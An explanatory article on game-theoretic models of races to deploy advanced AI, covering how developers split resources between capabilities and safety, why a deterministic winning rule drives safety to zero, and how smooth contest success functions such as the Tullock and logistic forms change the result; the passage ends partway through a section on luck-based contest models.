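# Race models in which resources set each developer's chance of deploying first

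## The race, the deterministic rule and the jump in expected payoff

A technology race model uses game theory to describe rivals who each want to be first to deploy a powerful technology that might go badly wrong. The rivals are usually companies or states developing advanced artificial intelligence, though the same models fit new weapons and some laboratory biology. In all of these models, a developer cannot spend on safety what it spends on getting its system working sooner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the Manhattan Project as an early case. Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay so that the physicists could run more calculations and tests. The government pressed on, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb.

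AI developers have described a similar bind in public. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Wioletta Dziuda, who has built her own race model, says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that fears a catastrophe may as well keep racing and hope to win, because the catastrophe would hit it whether or not it was in the market.

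### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Suppose two developers each have fixed resources k, meaning everything they can spend on the project, including money, computing power and staff. Each developer chooses only its capability share r, the fraction of its resources that goes into making the system work. The remaining 1 − r goes into safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from a similar setup, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

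Two probabilities follow from these choices. The win probability f is the chance that a developer deploys before its rival, and it depends on both developers' resources and shares. The safety probability s is the chance that a developer's system causes no disaster if that developer deploys first, and it falls as the developer's own r rises.

Each developer values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at b, which lies between 0 and 1, and the difference e = 1 − b is called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a developer regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster, so b is 0.6.

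A developer choosing r cannot know which outcome it will get. It can weigh the value of each by its probability and add them up, and the sum is its expected payoff. For developer 1:

V₁ = f·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂

The first term covers cases in which developer 1 deploys first, and the second covers cases in which its rival does. If f is 0.6, s₁ is 0.5, s₂ is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. Developer 1 has a stake in its rival's safety here, because it gets some payoff if the rival deploys first safely, but none if the rival causes a disaster.

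Developer 1's best response to a given r₂ is whichever r₁ makes V₁ largest. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of shares that are best responses to each other, so neither developer can gain by changing its share alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than their favourite coffee. If one friend goes to either shop, the other does best to follow, so meeting at either one is an equilibrium. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and some players, or in a race possibly all of them, may dislike the one they are in.

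### The deterministic rule

The simplest choice of f is the deterministic rule, under which the developer with the greater capability effort, k times r, is certain to deploy first. So f is 1 for the developer that is ahead, however small its lead, and 0 for the one behind. If they are exactly level, f is 1/2 for each.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post by the LessWrong user rk, who did much of the work with Nuño Sempere, uses a race of this kind to find out which assumption causes the problem. Suppose, for example, that the two developers have equal resources, so the larger r wins. Suppose also that the safety probability is 1 − r and that a rival's success is worth nothing (b = 0, e = 1).

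Suppose both developers put half their resources into capabilities. Each deploys first with probability 0.5, and the system is safe with probability 0.5, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If one of them raises its share to 0.51, the probability that its system is safe falls to 0.49, but it is certain to deploy first. Its expected payoff rises to 0.49, and its rival's falls to zero.

The rival can reply by going to 0.52, which raises its expected payoff from nothing to 0.48. The first developer answers with 0.53, and so on until both reach r = 1, the only stable outcome. At any tie below that, either developer can nearly double its expected payoff with a small enough step ahead. At any pair of unequal shares, the developer behind gets nothing and can get something by overtaking, unless the leader has already put everything into capabilities. In that case, the leader would do better to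 drop back towards its rival and recover some safety. This resembles a price war between two shops that sell the same good, where the cheaper shop gets every customer and both end up selling at cost.

At r = 1 a disaster is certain and both developers expect a payoff of zero. Neither can raise its expected payoff alone, because a developer that moved some resources back into safety would lose the race to a rival whose system is certain to cause a disaster. If both had put nearly everything into safety, each would have expected close to 0.5.

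One might suspect that the result depends on the harsh assumption that a rival's safe success is worth nothing. The 2018 post denies this without giving the proof, but the algebra is short. At a tie, each developer expects (1 − r)(1 + b)/2, because the system is safe with probability 1 − r and is equally likely to be its own or its rival's. A developer that moves ahead by a small step d expects 1 − r − d. The move pays whenever

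d < e(1 − r)/2

and as long as e is above zero and some safety is left, there is always a step small enough to satisfy this. A developer that has fallen behind has the same temptation. It expects b(1 − r) if it stays where it is, with r now the leader's share, and almost 1 − r if it edges past.

The table gives the expected payoffs for four starting ties. The payoff from moving ahead does not depend on b, because the developer that moves ahead is certain to win.

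| Capability share at the tie | Payoff after moving 0.01 ahead | Payoff at the tie, b = 0 | Payoff at the tie, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With b at 0.8, the gain from moving ahead is much smaller, and by 0.90 a step of 0.01 no longer raises a developer's expected payoff, though a step of 0.005 still does. The developers undercut each other in smaller and smaller steps and reach the same outcome.

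Lower enmity therefore reduces the temptation to move ahead but does not remove it, because the expected payoff jumps at the point where the two efforts are equal. A developer expects b(1 − r) just behind its rival and 1 − r just ahead, a difference of e(1 − r). The extra risk of moving from just behind to just ahead can be made as small as the developer likes, so the post concludes that the gain always outweighs it.

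When enmity is exactly zero, neither developer has a reason to overtake the other and both can devote everything to safety, but at an enmity of 0.001 they undercut each other until neither has any safety left. It is hard to believe that such a slight preference for winning could change the behaviour of real laboratories this much, so a modeller who gets this result should probably examine the winning rule before drawing any conclusion about AI.

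### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known race model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), uses the deterministic rule. Its results are less bleak than those of the worked example because its teams differ in ability. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, and its s is the probability that the project succeeds without a disaster. The payoffs are the ones above: 1 for a team's own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for another team's success.

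The worked example is the 2013 model with two equally capable teams, since putting a share r into capabilities and being safe with probability 1 − r amounts to choosing s = 1 − r. With unequal teams, the two set-ups differ. In the 2013 model, full safety lowers every team's score by one point, so a team with a capability of 3 can be perfectly safe and still score 2. But a developer that splits a fixed budget has no capability effort left if it puts everything into safety, however large the budget.

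Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under several assumptions about what the teams know of their own and each other's capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

where Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level s. The second team starts Δ behind, so to match the leader's score it has to accept a safety level of s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is s − Δ (very slightly less, since it must pass the leader), while its payoff from letting the leader win is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth it if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because it expects to win and will bear the consequences. It therefore chooses Δ/e, since any higher safety level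 would give the second team a reason to cut its own safety and pass.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of a disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety to 0.4. The second team is then indifferent between winning at a safety of 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, and standing aside, which would give it half of 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

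The formula gives the highest safety level at which the leader still keeps the second team from overtaking. When enmity is below 1, somewhat lower levels can also occur in equilibrium. A team that expects to lose gets the same payoff whatever safety level it chooses, so it may choose one that puts its score just below the leader's. The leader then cannot be any safer without losing the lead.

When Δ is zero, the leader's safety is still zero for any positive enmity, which is the undercutting result again. Small gaps are nearly as bad, and they are not rare. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas the average chance of disaster is two thirds for an enmity of 1 and about 42% for an enmity of 0.5. When the range of capabilities shrinks towards zero, so that skill hardly matters and cutting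 corners decides the race, the only equilibrium has no safety precautions.

The model is static, with each team choosing its level of safety once. The sequence of small cuts is a way of finding the equilibrium, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might also reach it this way, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others.

### Two meanings of "winner takes all"

People often call races like these "winner takes all", which can mean two things. The first is that the best performer is certain to win. The second is that one contestant gets the whole prize, however they win it. A lottery with a single jackpot fits only the second meaning, because no player is certain to win.

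*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compares three contests. In the first, the best performer wins the whole prize. In the second, a lottery awards the whole prize to one contestant, with chances proportional to performance. In the third, contestants share the prize in proportion to performance. Effort was highest when the best performer was sure to win, both in the equilibrium calculations and in the laboratory. No contestant could cause a disaster, so the experiment is evidence about how hard people compete, but not about how much safety they would give up.

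In writing on AI races, "winner-takes-all" mostly describes the prize. Roussel and colleagues use it for the top of their scale for the winner's advantage, and they represent uncertainty about who will win with a different parameter. In their leading example, Fudenberg and Koh use a formula that usually gives chances of winning to divide a prize into shares. A reader who sees a familiar contest formula therefore has to check whether it gives chances of winning or shares of the prize.

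Changing the prize does little for evenly matched rivals. Bova and colleagues add a Windfall Clause to the 2013 model, under which the winner gives a fixed part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which affects the developers' choices in the same way as a cut in enmity. Suppose the original enmity is 1, the pledge is half the profits, and firms value a donated dollar half as much as one of their own. Effective enmity falls to two thirds, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.3. If the gap is zero, safety stays at zero unless the winner pledges the entire prize, which leaves nothing to race for.

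A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, because we are uncertain about who will win and because a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. In the model, uncertainty alone is enough to remove the jump. A consolation prize makes the jump smaller, but removes it only if the prize varies smoothly with effort.

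### Two ways to repair the model

The undercutting argument assumes that the winner is certain and that developers can adjust their choices by arbitrarily small amounts, so changing either assumption could weaken it. One option is to make the choices discrete. The 2018 post mocks the idea of moving a minute fraction of a per cent of a researcher's effort from safety to capabilities, and Roussel and colleagues allow their states only two options, a pause with full safety or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The steps have to be large to make much difference, though. If the developers in the worked example could move only in whole percentage points, undercutting would still be worthwhile until both had reached 0.98.

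The other repair, which the post adopts, is to replace the deterministic rule with a win probability that rises smoothly with effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that the state with the highest performance wins for certain, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Suppose that moving from 0.50 to 0.51 raised a developer's chance of deploying first from 0.50 to only 0.505. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.247, so the move would no longer be worth making. Whether a move is worthwhile now depends on how much it raises the chance of winning and how much it reduces safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term decisiveness, m, for how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. When m is zero, effort makes no difference to who wins, and as m grows without limit, the win probability approaches the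 deterministic rule.

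## Replacing the rule with a probability: when to move resources from safety to capabilities

If the win probability rises smoothly with effort, a developer can work out whether moving slightly more resources from safety to capabilities would raise its expected payoff. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives the condition for this with two developers. It doesn't assume a particular formula for the win probability, so the result applies to any smooth formula in which more effort raises that probability.

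In the post, rk writes developer 1's win probability as f(k₁, r₁, k₂, r₂), with its own resources and capability share first and its rival's after them. One of the two always deploys first, and the same function applies to both, so

f(k₁, r₁, k₂, r₂) = 1 − f(k₂, r₂, k₁, r₁)

If the developers have equal resources and equal shares, the same number appears on both sides of this equation, and it must be 1/2. The safety probability s(k, r) depends only on a developer's own resources and share. It depends on both because a tenth of a very large budget may buy more safety than half of a small one.

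The post lets a developer's own safe success be worth any amount a greater than b, where the earlier examples set it at 1. The expected payoff becomes

V₁ = f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂

The values a and b are constants. Spending more on safety makes a good outcome more likely but not more valuable, and a developer that succeeds first gains nothing by succeeding sooner.

### Deriving the condition

Suppose developer 1 raises r₁ slightly while its rival's share and both budgets stay the same. Let f′ and s₁′ be the rates at which developer 1's win probability and safety probability change as r₁ rises. Normally f′ is positive and s₁′ is negative. The rival's safety, s₂, does not change.

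Both f and s₁ change in the product f·a·s₁, so by the product rule it changes at the rate f′·a·s₁ + f·a·s₁′. Only f changes in (1 − f)·b·s₂, which therefore falls at the rate f′·b·s₂. Together they give

V₁′ = f′·a·s₁ + f·a·s₁′ − f′·b·s₂

The shift is worthwhile if V₁′ is above zero. Putting the gains on the left and the loss on the right gives

f′·(a·s₁ − b·s₂) > f·a·(−s₁′)

The left side is the increase in the developer's chance of deploying first, multiplied by how much better off it is when it deploys first than when its rival does. The right side is the loss of safety in cases where the developer would have deployed first anyway.

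Dividing both sides by f′·a·s₁, which is positive, and swapping them over gives

(f/f′)·(−s₁′/s₁) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁)

Multiplying by f/f′ is the same as dividing by f′/f, so the condition becomes

(−s₁′/s₁) ÷ (f′/f) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁)

A developer should move resources to capabilities only if the relative fall in its safety, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than its relative loss if the rival wins. The post writes this relative loss as 1 − αβ, where α is b/a and β is s₂/s₁.

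### What the terms mean

A relative fall is measured against the current level. A drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is a relative fall of 2%, while a drop from 0.10 to 0.09 is a relative fall of 10%. The left side of the condition is therefore the percentage of its safety that a developer gives up for each 1% it adds to its chance of winning.

On the right side, a·s₁ is the developer's expected payoff if it deploys first, and b·s₂ is its expected payoff if its rival does. The first example of an expected payoff used f = 0.6, s₁ = 0.5, s₂ = 0.8 and b = 0.5, which gave 0.46. Deploying first is worth 0.5 to that developer and losing is worth 0.4, so its relative loss is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. It should therefore accept a fall in safety of at most 0.2% for each 1% rise in its chance of winning. A 1% rise takes f to 0.606, and a 0.2% fall takes s₁ to 0.499, which leaves the expected payoff at 0.46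 to four decimal places. If safety fell to 0.498 instead, the payoff would drop to 0.4594.

The condition compares percentage changes because a developer succeeds only if it deploys first and avoids a disaster, which has probability f·s₁. A 1% rise in f roughly cancels a 1% fall in s₁. If the rival's success is worth nothing to the developer, the right side of the condition is 1, and the developer should make f·s₁ as large as it can. If the rival's success is worth something, the developer should give up less safety for the same gain in f, because the rival would have won some of the extra races safely. When the two developers are equally safe and a is 1, the right side is 1 − b, which is enmity. With an enmity of 0.1, a developer should give up at most 0.1% of its safety for each 1% it adds to its chance of winning.

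The condition for shifting resources to capabilities is also easier to meet for a developer that is far behind. Going from a 10% chance of winning to 11% is a relative rise of 10%, while going from 50% to 51% is a rise of only 2%. A developer that is far behind also rarely suffers the consequences of its own lower safety, because it rarely wins.

### How the deterministic rule returns

Take a tie between two equally safe developers. Each has a win probability of 1/2, so the relative rise f′/f is 2f′, and moving ahead pays if

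(relative fall in safety) ÷ 2f′ < e

As the win probability gets steeper at the tie, f′ grows and the left side shrinks toward zero. In the limit, any positive enmity makes the move worthwhile, which is the undercutting result. In the earlier worked example, where the safety probability was 1 − r, the relative fall is 1/(1 − r). With both shares at 0.5 and an enmity of 1, a developer should make the move only if f′ is above 1. The move was not worthwhile in the earlier example of a smooth win probability because f′ was only 0.5.

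Armstrong and colleagues use a special case of this condition in one version of their game, in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If all of them choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n, and a team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. It gains ε·s·e/μ from winning more often and loses ε/n from being less safe when it wins. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above μ/(e·n).

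With two teams and an enmity of 1, the teams have a reason to cut safety until it reaches 0.5 if the range of capabilities, μ, is 1, 0.1 if μ is 0.2, and 0.01 if μ is 0.02. The slope of the win probability at a tie is 1/μ, so a smaller μ brings the game closer to the deterministic rule.

The condition is useless under the deterministic rule, because the slope of the win probability is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the probability jumps and has no slope. A smooth but very steep win probability also causes trouble, because the condition compares only small steps. Suppose μ is 0.02, enmity is 1, and one team has a safety level of 0.6 while its rival is at 0.5. The first team cannot win, and a small cut in safety would not change that, so V₁′ is zero. But if it cut its safety to 0.48, it would be certain to win, and its expected payoff would rise from zero to 0.48. A modeller should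 therefore calculate V₁ over the whole range of r₁ before relying on the slope at one point.

### Larger steps

Some models give each side only two options, so the modeller can compare the expected payoffs directly. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, states choose between a safe pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, has the same role as enmity.

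Suppose two states have equal chances of winning and both plan to pause, but one considers racing instead. If W is 1, its expected payoff from pausing is 0.5, so racing is worthwhile only if it raises that state's chance of winning above about 0.59. If W is 0.5, the chance must rise above about 0.71. If W is 0.3 or less, racing would not be worth the extra risk even if it guaranteed victory.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar comparison in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to develop artificial general intelligence gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x < 1/2.

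If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This again trades safety for a better chance of winning. But in the RAND model, a country that accelerates brings on the cost c even if its rival wins the race, whereas a careless developer in rk's model does harm only if it deploys first.

### The rival's choice stays fixed

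The condition assumes that the rival does not react. It shows which way one developer can shift resources to raise its expected payoff, and it applies even if the developers are not at an equilibrium.

In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, whether a country should accelerate can depend heavily on what its rival does. Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 2. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 but loses it 2, so it should keep to the baseline too. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c whatever the first one does, so the first should accelerate and gain 1.2 at no extra cost. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which both countries keep to the baseline and another in which both accelerate, and a country that knew only its own costs and prizes could not tell which choice was better.

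In rk's model the rival's choice affects both s₂ and f. If the rival moves resources from safety to capabilities, s₂ falls, so a victory for the rival becomes worse and the right side of the condition rises. The developer's own chance of winning also falls, and f′ may go up or down, so the effect on the left side depends on the formula for f. The rival has its own condition. At a best response, the two sides of a developer's condition are equal unless its capability share is 0 or 1. In an equilibrium, both developers choose best responses.

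A developer that expects its rivals to react should factor that in. According to the University of Chicago's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. That firm gains more from caution than the condition implies, because its rivals also become safer.

How much one laboratory reduces risk by slowing down depends on how strongly its rivals respond. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize, where their chances of winning vary smoothly with their arrival dates. In the model, if one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction it would get if every laboratory adopted that pace.

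Gan also separates three reasons for a laboratory to speed up. It prefers to receive its payoff sooner, it bears only part of the extra risk its speed creates, and speeding up improves its odds of winning the prize. The 2018 post's model gives no weight to time. In that model only the developer that deploys first can cause a disaster, while in Gan's any laboratory can cause a catastrophe that hits all of them.

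In Gan's example, three laboratories each put half of their computing power into capability research. One more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by 0.083. Impatience and the shared risk would justify racing only if a month of delay lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest. Gan set the sensitivity of the contest at the level that makes laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest's large share follows from that choice and is not a measurement.

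### Failure, catastrophe and a cautious rival

The 2018 post applies the condition to four situations. Two of its answers need a small correction, and its answer for a reckless rival is wrong. In what follows, a = 1.

In one case, a lone developer is trying to succeed by a deadline, and f is its chance of doing so. If it fails, the world carries on as before, which the post treats as nature winning the race by "deploying" a perfectly safe system. So s₂ is 1, and b is the value of carrying on, including the chance of a good outcome later.

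The post then sets s₂/s₁ to 1, which is correct only if the developer's own system is certain to be safe. In general the ratio is 1/s₁, so the right side of the condition is 1 − b/s₁. For a developer with a safety probability (s₁) of 0.7 that values carrying on (b) at 0.6, the right side is about 0.14, compared with 0.4 in the post's version.

The correction changes when a developer should wait. According to the post, a lone developer should do only safety research if waiting is worth more than a successful project now, which is a demanding condition. With the correction, the developer should move resources towards safety whenever b is above s₁. For example, if its system has a 70% chance of being safe today and waiting would give the world an 80% chance of an equally good outcome later, it should slow down. A developer that expects the coming decades to be unstable would value waiting less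 and might reasonably press on.

In the next case, a disaster would be far worse than a rival's victory. The post's example is an s-risk, a future with suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose a developer values its own success at 10, its rival's at 5 and a disaster at −1,000. Adding 1,000 to each value makes them 1,010, 1,005 and 0. Dividing the second by the first gives a b of about 0.995. The developer still prefers to win, but its enmity is only 0.005.

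When b is close to 1, the right side of the condition is roughly 1 − s₂/s₁, so a developer that is no safer than its rival has almost no reason to move resources to capabilities. If a developer's safety probability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.6, the right side is about a third. It may then be right for the safer developer to give up some safety to keep its rival from winning, which is the familiar argument that the careful side has to stay ahead.

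The post describes the right side of the condition in this case as the relative increase in the risk of unfriendly AI if the rival wins. That wording can mislead when both developers are quite safe, because the right side is the relative fall in the chance of a safe outcome. With safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, a victory for the rival doubles the risk from 1% to 2%, but the right side is only about 0.01.

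If the rival is more cautious, meaning that its safety probability is higher than the developer's (s₂/s₁ is above 1), the post concludes that the developer should shift resources away from capabilities. This follows only if b·s₂ is larger than s₁, which means the developer is better off when its rival deploys first. For example, if s₁ is 0.5, s₂ is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the developer values its rival's victory at 0.4 and its own at 0.5, so speeding up could still be right even though the rival is safer.

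If b were 0.7, the rival's victory would be worth 0.56, making it the better outcome. Speeding up would then make the developer's own system less safe and the rival's victory less likely, so the developer must benefit from moving resources to safety. With these safety probabilities, that is true whenever b is above 0.625, that is, whenever enmity is below 0.375. The developer need not give up the race altogether, because its system becomes safer as it slows down, and at some point its own victory may become the better outcome again.

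### A reckless rival

Now suppose the rival is likely to deploy first and unlikely to be safe. The developer starts with a win probability p and a safety probability q, and the rival has a lower safety probability, s₂. As the developer moves resources to capabilities, its win probability rises linearly from p to 1/2 and its safety probability falls linearly from q to s₂. It reaches both endpoints when its allocation matches the rival's. The calculation sets b at 1, so the developer values a safe outcome equally whoever achieves it.

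The post tells the developer to shift resources if

(q − s₂)/(1/2 − p) < 1 − s₂/q

The right side is correct. The left side divides the absolute fall in safety by the absolute rise in the chance of winning, although the general condition calls for relative changes. (The inequality also simplifies to q + p < 1/2, while the post prints q − p < 1/2.)

A commenter spotted the error, and rk accepted the correction. The relative fall in safety is (q − s₂)/q, which equals the right side, and the relative rise in the chance of winning is (1/2 − p)/p. Cancelling the common factor leaves p/(1/2 − p) < 1, or

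p < 1/4

So the developer should shift resources only if its chance of winning starts below a quarter, and it should stop when that chance reaches a quarter.

To compare the two rules, let p be 0.1, q be 0.8 and s₂ be 0.4. Under the post's original rule, the left side is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the developer should not shift any resources from safety to capabilities. Under the rule that uses relative changes, safety falls by 50% over the whole range while the chance of winning rises by 400%. The ratio is 0.125, which is below 0.5, so the developer should shift resources.

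| Chance of deploying first | Own safety | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4400 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.4600 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.4625 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.4600 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.4400 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |

The developer does best at a win probability of 0.25, as the correction predicts. Because b is 1, the expected payoff equals the chance of avoiding disaster, so the shift lowers the risk of disaster from 56% to 53.75%. Matching the rival completely would raise the risk to 60%, since both systems would be equally unsafe.

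The quarter has a simple explanation. When b is 1, the expected payoff can be written as

V₁ = s₂ + f·(s₁ − s₂)

The developer makes the outcome safer only if it deploys first, and then only by the difference between its safety level and the rival's. In this example that difference is 0.5 − f, so the developer should maximize f·(0.5 − f). The product is zero when f is 0, because the developer never deploys first, and when f is 0.5, because it is no safer than its rival. It is largest at f = 0.25. Other values of q and s₂ would change the size of the gain but not the best value of f.

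That result depends on the straight lines and on zero enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the developer does best at a win probability of 0.35, where the risk of disaster is 54.75%. With an enmity of 1, the best win probability rises to 0.45 and the risk to 57.75%, which is higher than if the developer had not reacted to the reckless rival.

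## Choosing the formula for the chance of deploying first

The condition for moving resources to capabilities holds for any smooth win probability, but a modeller needs a specific formula before putting numbers into the condition. Economists call such a formula a contest success function. It turns each contestant's effort into a chance of winning, and they use it for lawsuits, wars, elections and advertising as well as for patents. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it with a production function, which turns a firm's inputs into output, but here the output is a probability and a rival's inputs reduce it.

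In the formulas below, x is a developer's capability effort, k·r.

### The ratio form and the logistic form

Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in "Efficient Rent-Seeking" (1980), which deals with people who spend money to win a privilege. With two developers it is

f = x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the logistic form as an alternative:

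f = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(x₁ − x₂)))

where exp(z) is 2.718 raised to the power z. The formulas are easier to compare as odds, meaning developer 1's chance of winning divided by its rival's. In the ratio form the odds are (x₁/x₂)^m, so only the ratio of the two efforts matters. In the logistic form they are exp(m(x₁ − x₂)), so only the difference matters.

Suppose the efforts are 3 and 2, and then both developers double their efforts to 6 and 4. The table shows the leader's chance of deploying first.

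| Decisiveness m | Ratio, 3 against 2 | Ratio, 6 against 4 | Logistic, 3 against 2 | Logistic, 6 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If both developers double their effort, their chances of deploying first stay the same in the ratio form. In the logistic form, the gap in effort doubles, so the leader becomes much more likely to deploy first.

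The decisiveness parameter, m, also has a different effect in each formula. In the ratio form, doubling its effort multiplies a developer's odds by 2^m, while in the logistic form, each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds by exp(m). Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins, are the limiting case of the ratio form as m grows. Economists usually call a contest with the deterministic rule an all-pay auction.

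The condition for shifting resources uses f′/f, the relative rise in the win probability as r₁ increases. Differentiating the two formulas gives

ratio form: f′/f = m(1 − f)/r₁

logistic form: f′/f = m·k₁(1 − f)

At a tie with both shares at 0.5 and m = 1, the ratio form gives f′ = 0.5, the same slope as in the earlier example of a smooth win probability. The budget k₁ appears in the logistic expression but not in the ratio one, so if two equal developers both double their budgets and keep their shares the same, f′ doubles under the logistic form and stays the same under the ratio form. How much this affects safety depends on both developers' choices.

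### Waiting for a breakthrough

A model of waiting times leads to the ratio form. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set up a patent race in which each firm's completion date is random and the earliest date wins. Let developer 1 have a success rate of 0.3 a year and developer 2 a rate of 0.2. In any short interval, each developer's chance of a breakthrough is its rate times the length of the interval, however long it has already been working. (A rate of 0.3 is slightly different from a 30% chance in a year. A developer with that rate succeeds within a year with probability 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%.)

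The chance that neither has succeeded by time t is exp(−0.3t) × exp(−0.2t) = exp(−0.5t). Developer 1 wins at about time t if nobody has succeeded before and it succeeds just then, which has probability 0.3·exp(−0.5t) per unit of time. Adding this up over all t gives

f = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

The mean wait for the first breakthrough is 1/0.5, or two years, and the chance that nobody has succeeded after three years is exp(−1.5), or 22%. If each developer's rate of success is proportional to x^m, where x is its effort, its chance of winning is given by the ratio form with decisiveness m. When the rate is proportional to effort itself, m = 1. An m below 1 means that doubling a project's effort less than doubles its rate of success, perhaps because its researchers get in each other's way.

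A second derivation gives the same formula without using dates. Suppose each developer pays for independent experiments, and the developer with the best result wins. If developer 1 runs three experiments and developer 2 runs two, each of the five is equally likely to give the best result, so developer 1 wins with probability 3/5.

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that both kinds of competition can be the same game as Tullock's contest. Jia and colleagues explain that the conditions are fairly strict. In the tournament of experiments, effort comes in whole numbers, and the prize rises in value with the total number of experiments because more experiments produce a better winning idea. (A change to the distribution of ideas makes the tournament match a contest with a fixed prize.) In the patent race, m cannot be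 above 1, the prize cannot be too large, and the firms must discount the future very little.

Discounting makes a prize that arrives later worth less. With a discount rate of 5% a year and a prize of 1, the race above is worth 0.3/0.55 = 0.545 to developer 1 before its costs, compared with 0.6 without discounting.

Baye and Hoppe's result supports using the ratio form for the chance of winning a research race, but it doesn't justify copying the equilibrium of a rent-seeking contest into a model of AI safety. In Tullock's contest, a player spends money on effort whether it wins or loses. A developer with a fixed budget increases its effort by putting less of that budget into safety, and the reduced safety lowers its payoff only if it deploys first.

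The waiting-time model can also allow for a race that nobody wins. Jia and colleagues describe a formula with a constant added to the denominator, which can be thought of as the effort of a third contestant, "Nature", whose victory is a draw. Suppose a ban might end the race above, at a rate of 0.1 a year. The two developers then win with probabilities of 50% and 33%, and the ban comes first with probability 17%. Since it is no longer certain that one of the developers will deploy, the model needs a separate payoff for a draw.

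### Luck added to performance

The logistic form comes from a different model, in which each developer's performance is its effort plus random luck, and the developer with the better performance deploys first. The formula for f then depends on how the luck is distributed.

The logistic form requires luck to follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random values, such as a river's highest level in a year. Under the standard Gumbel distribution, luck falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Large strokes of good luck are more common than equally large strokes of bad luck, which seems reasonable for research.

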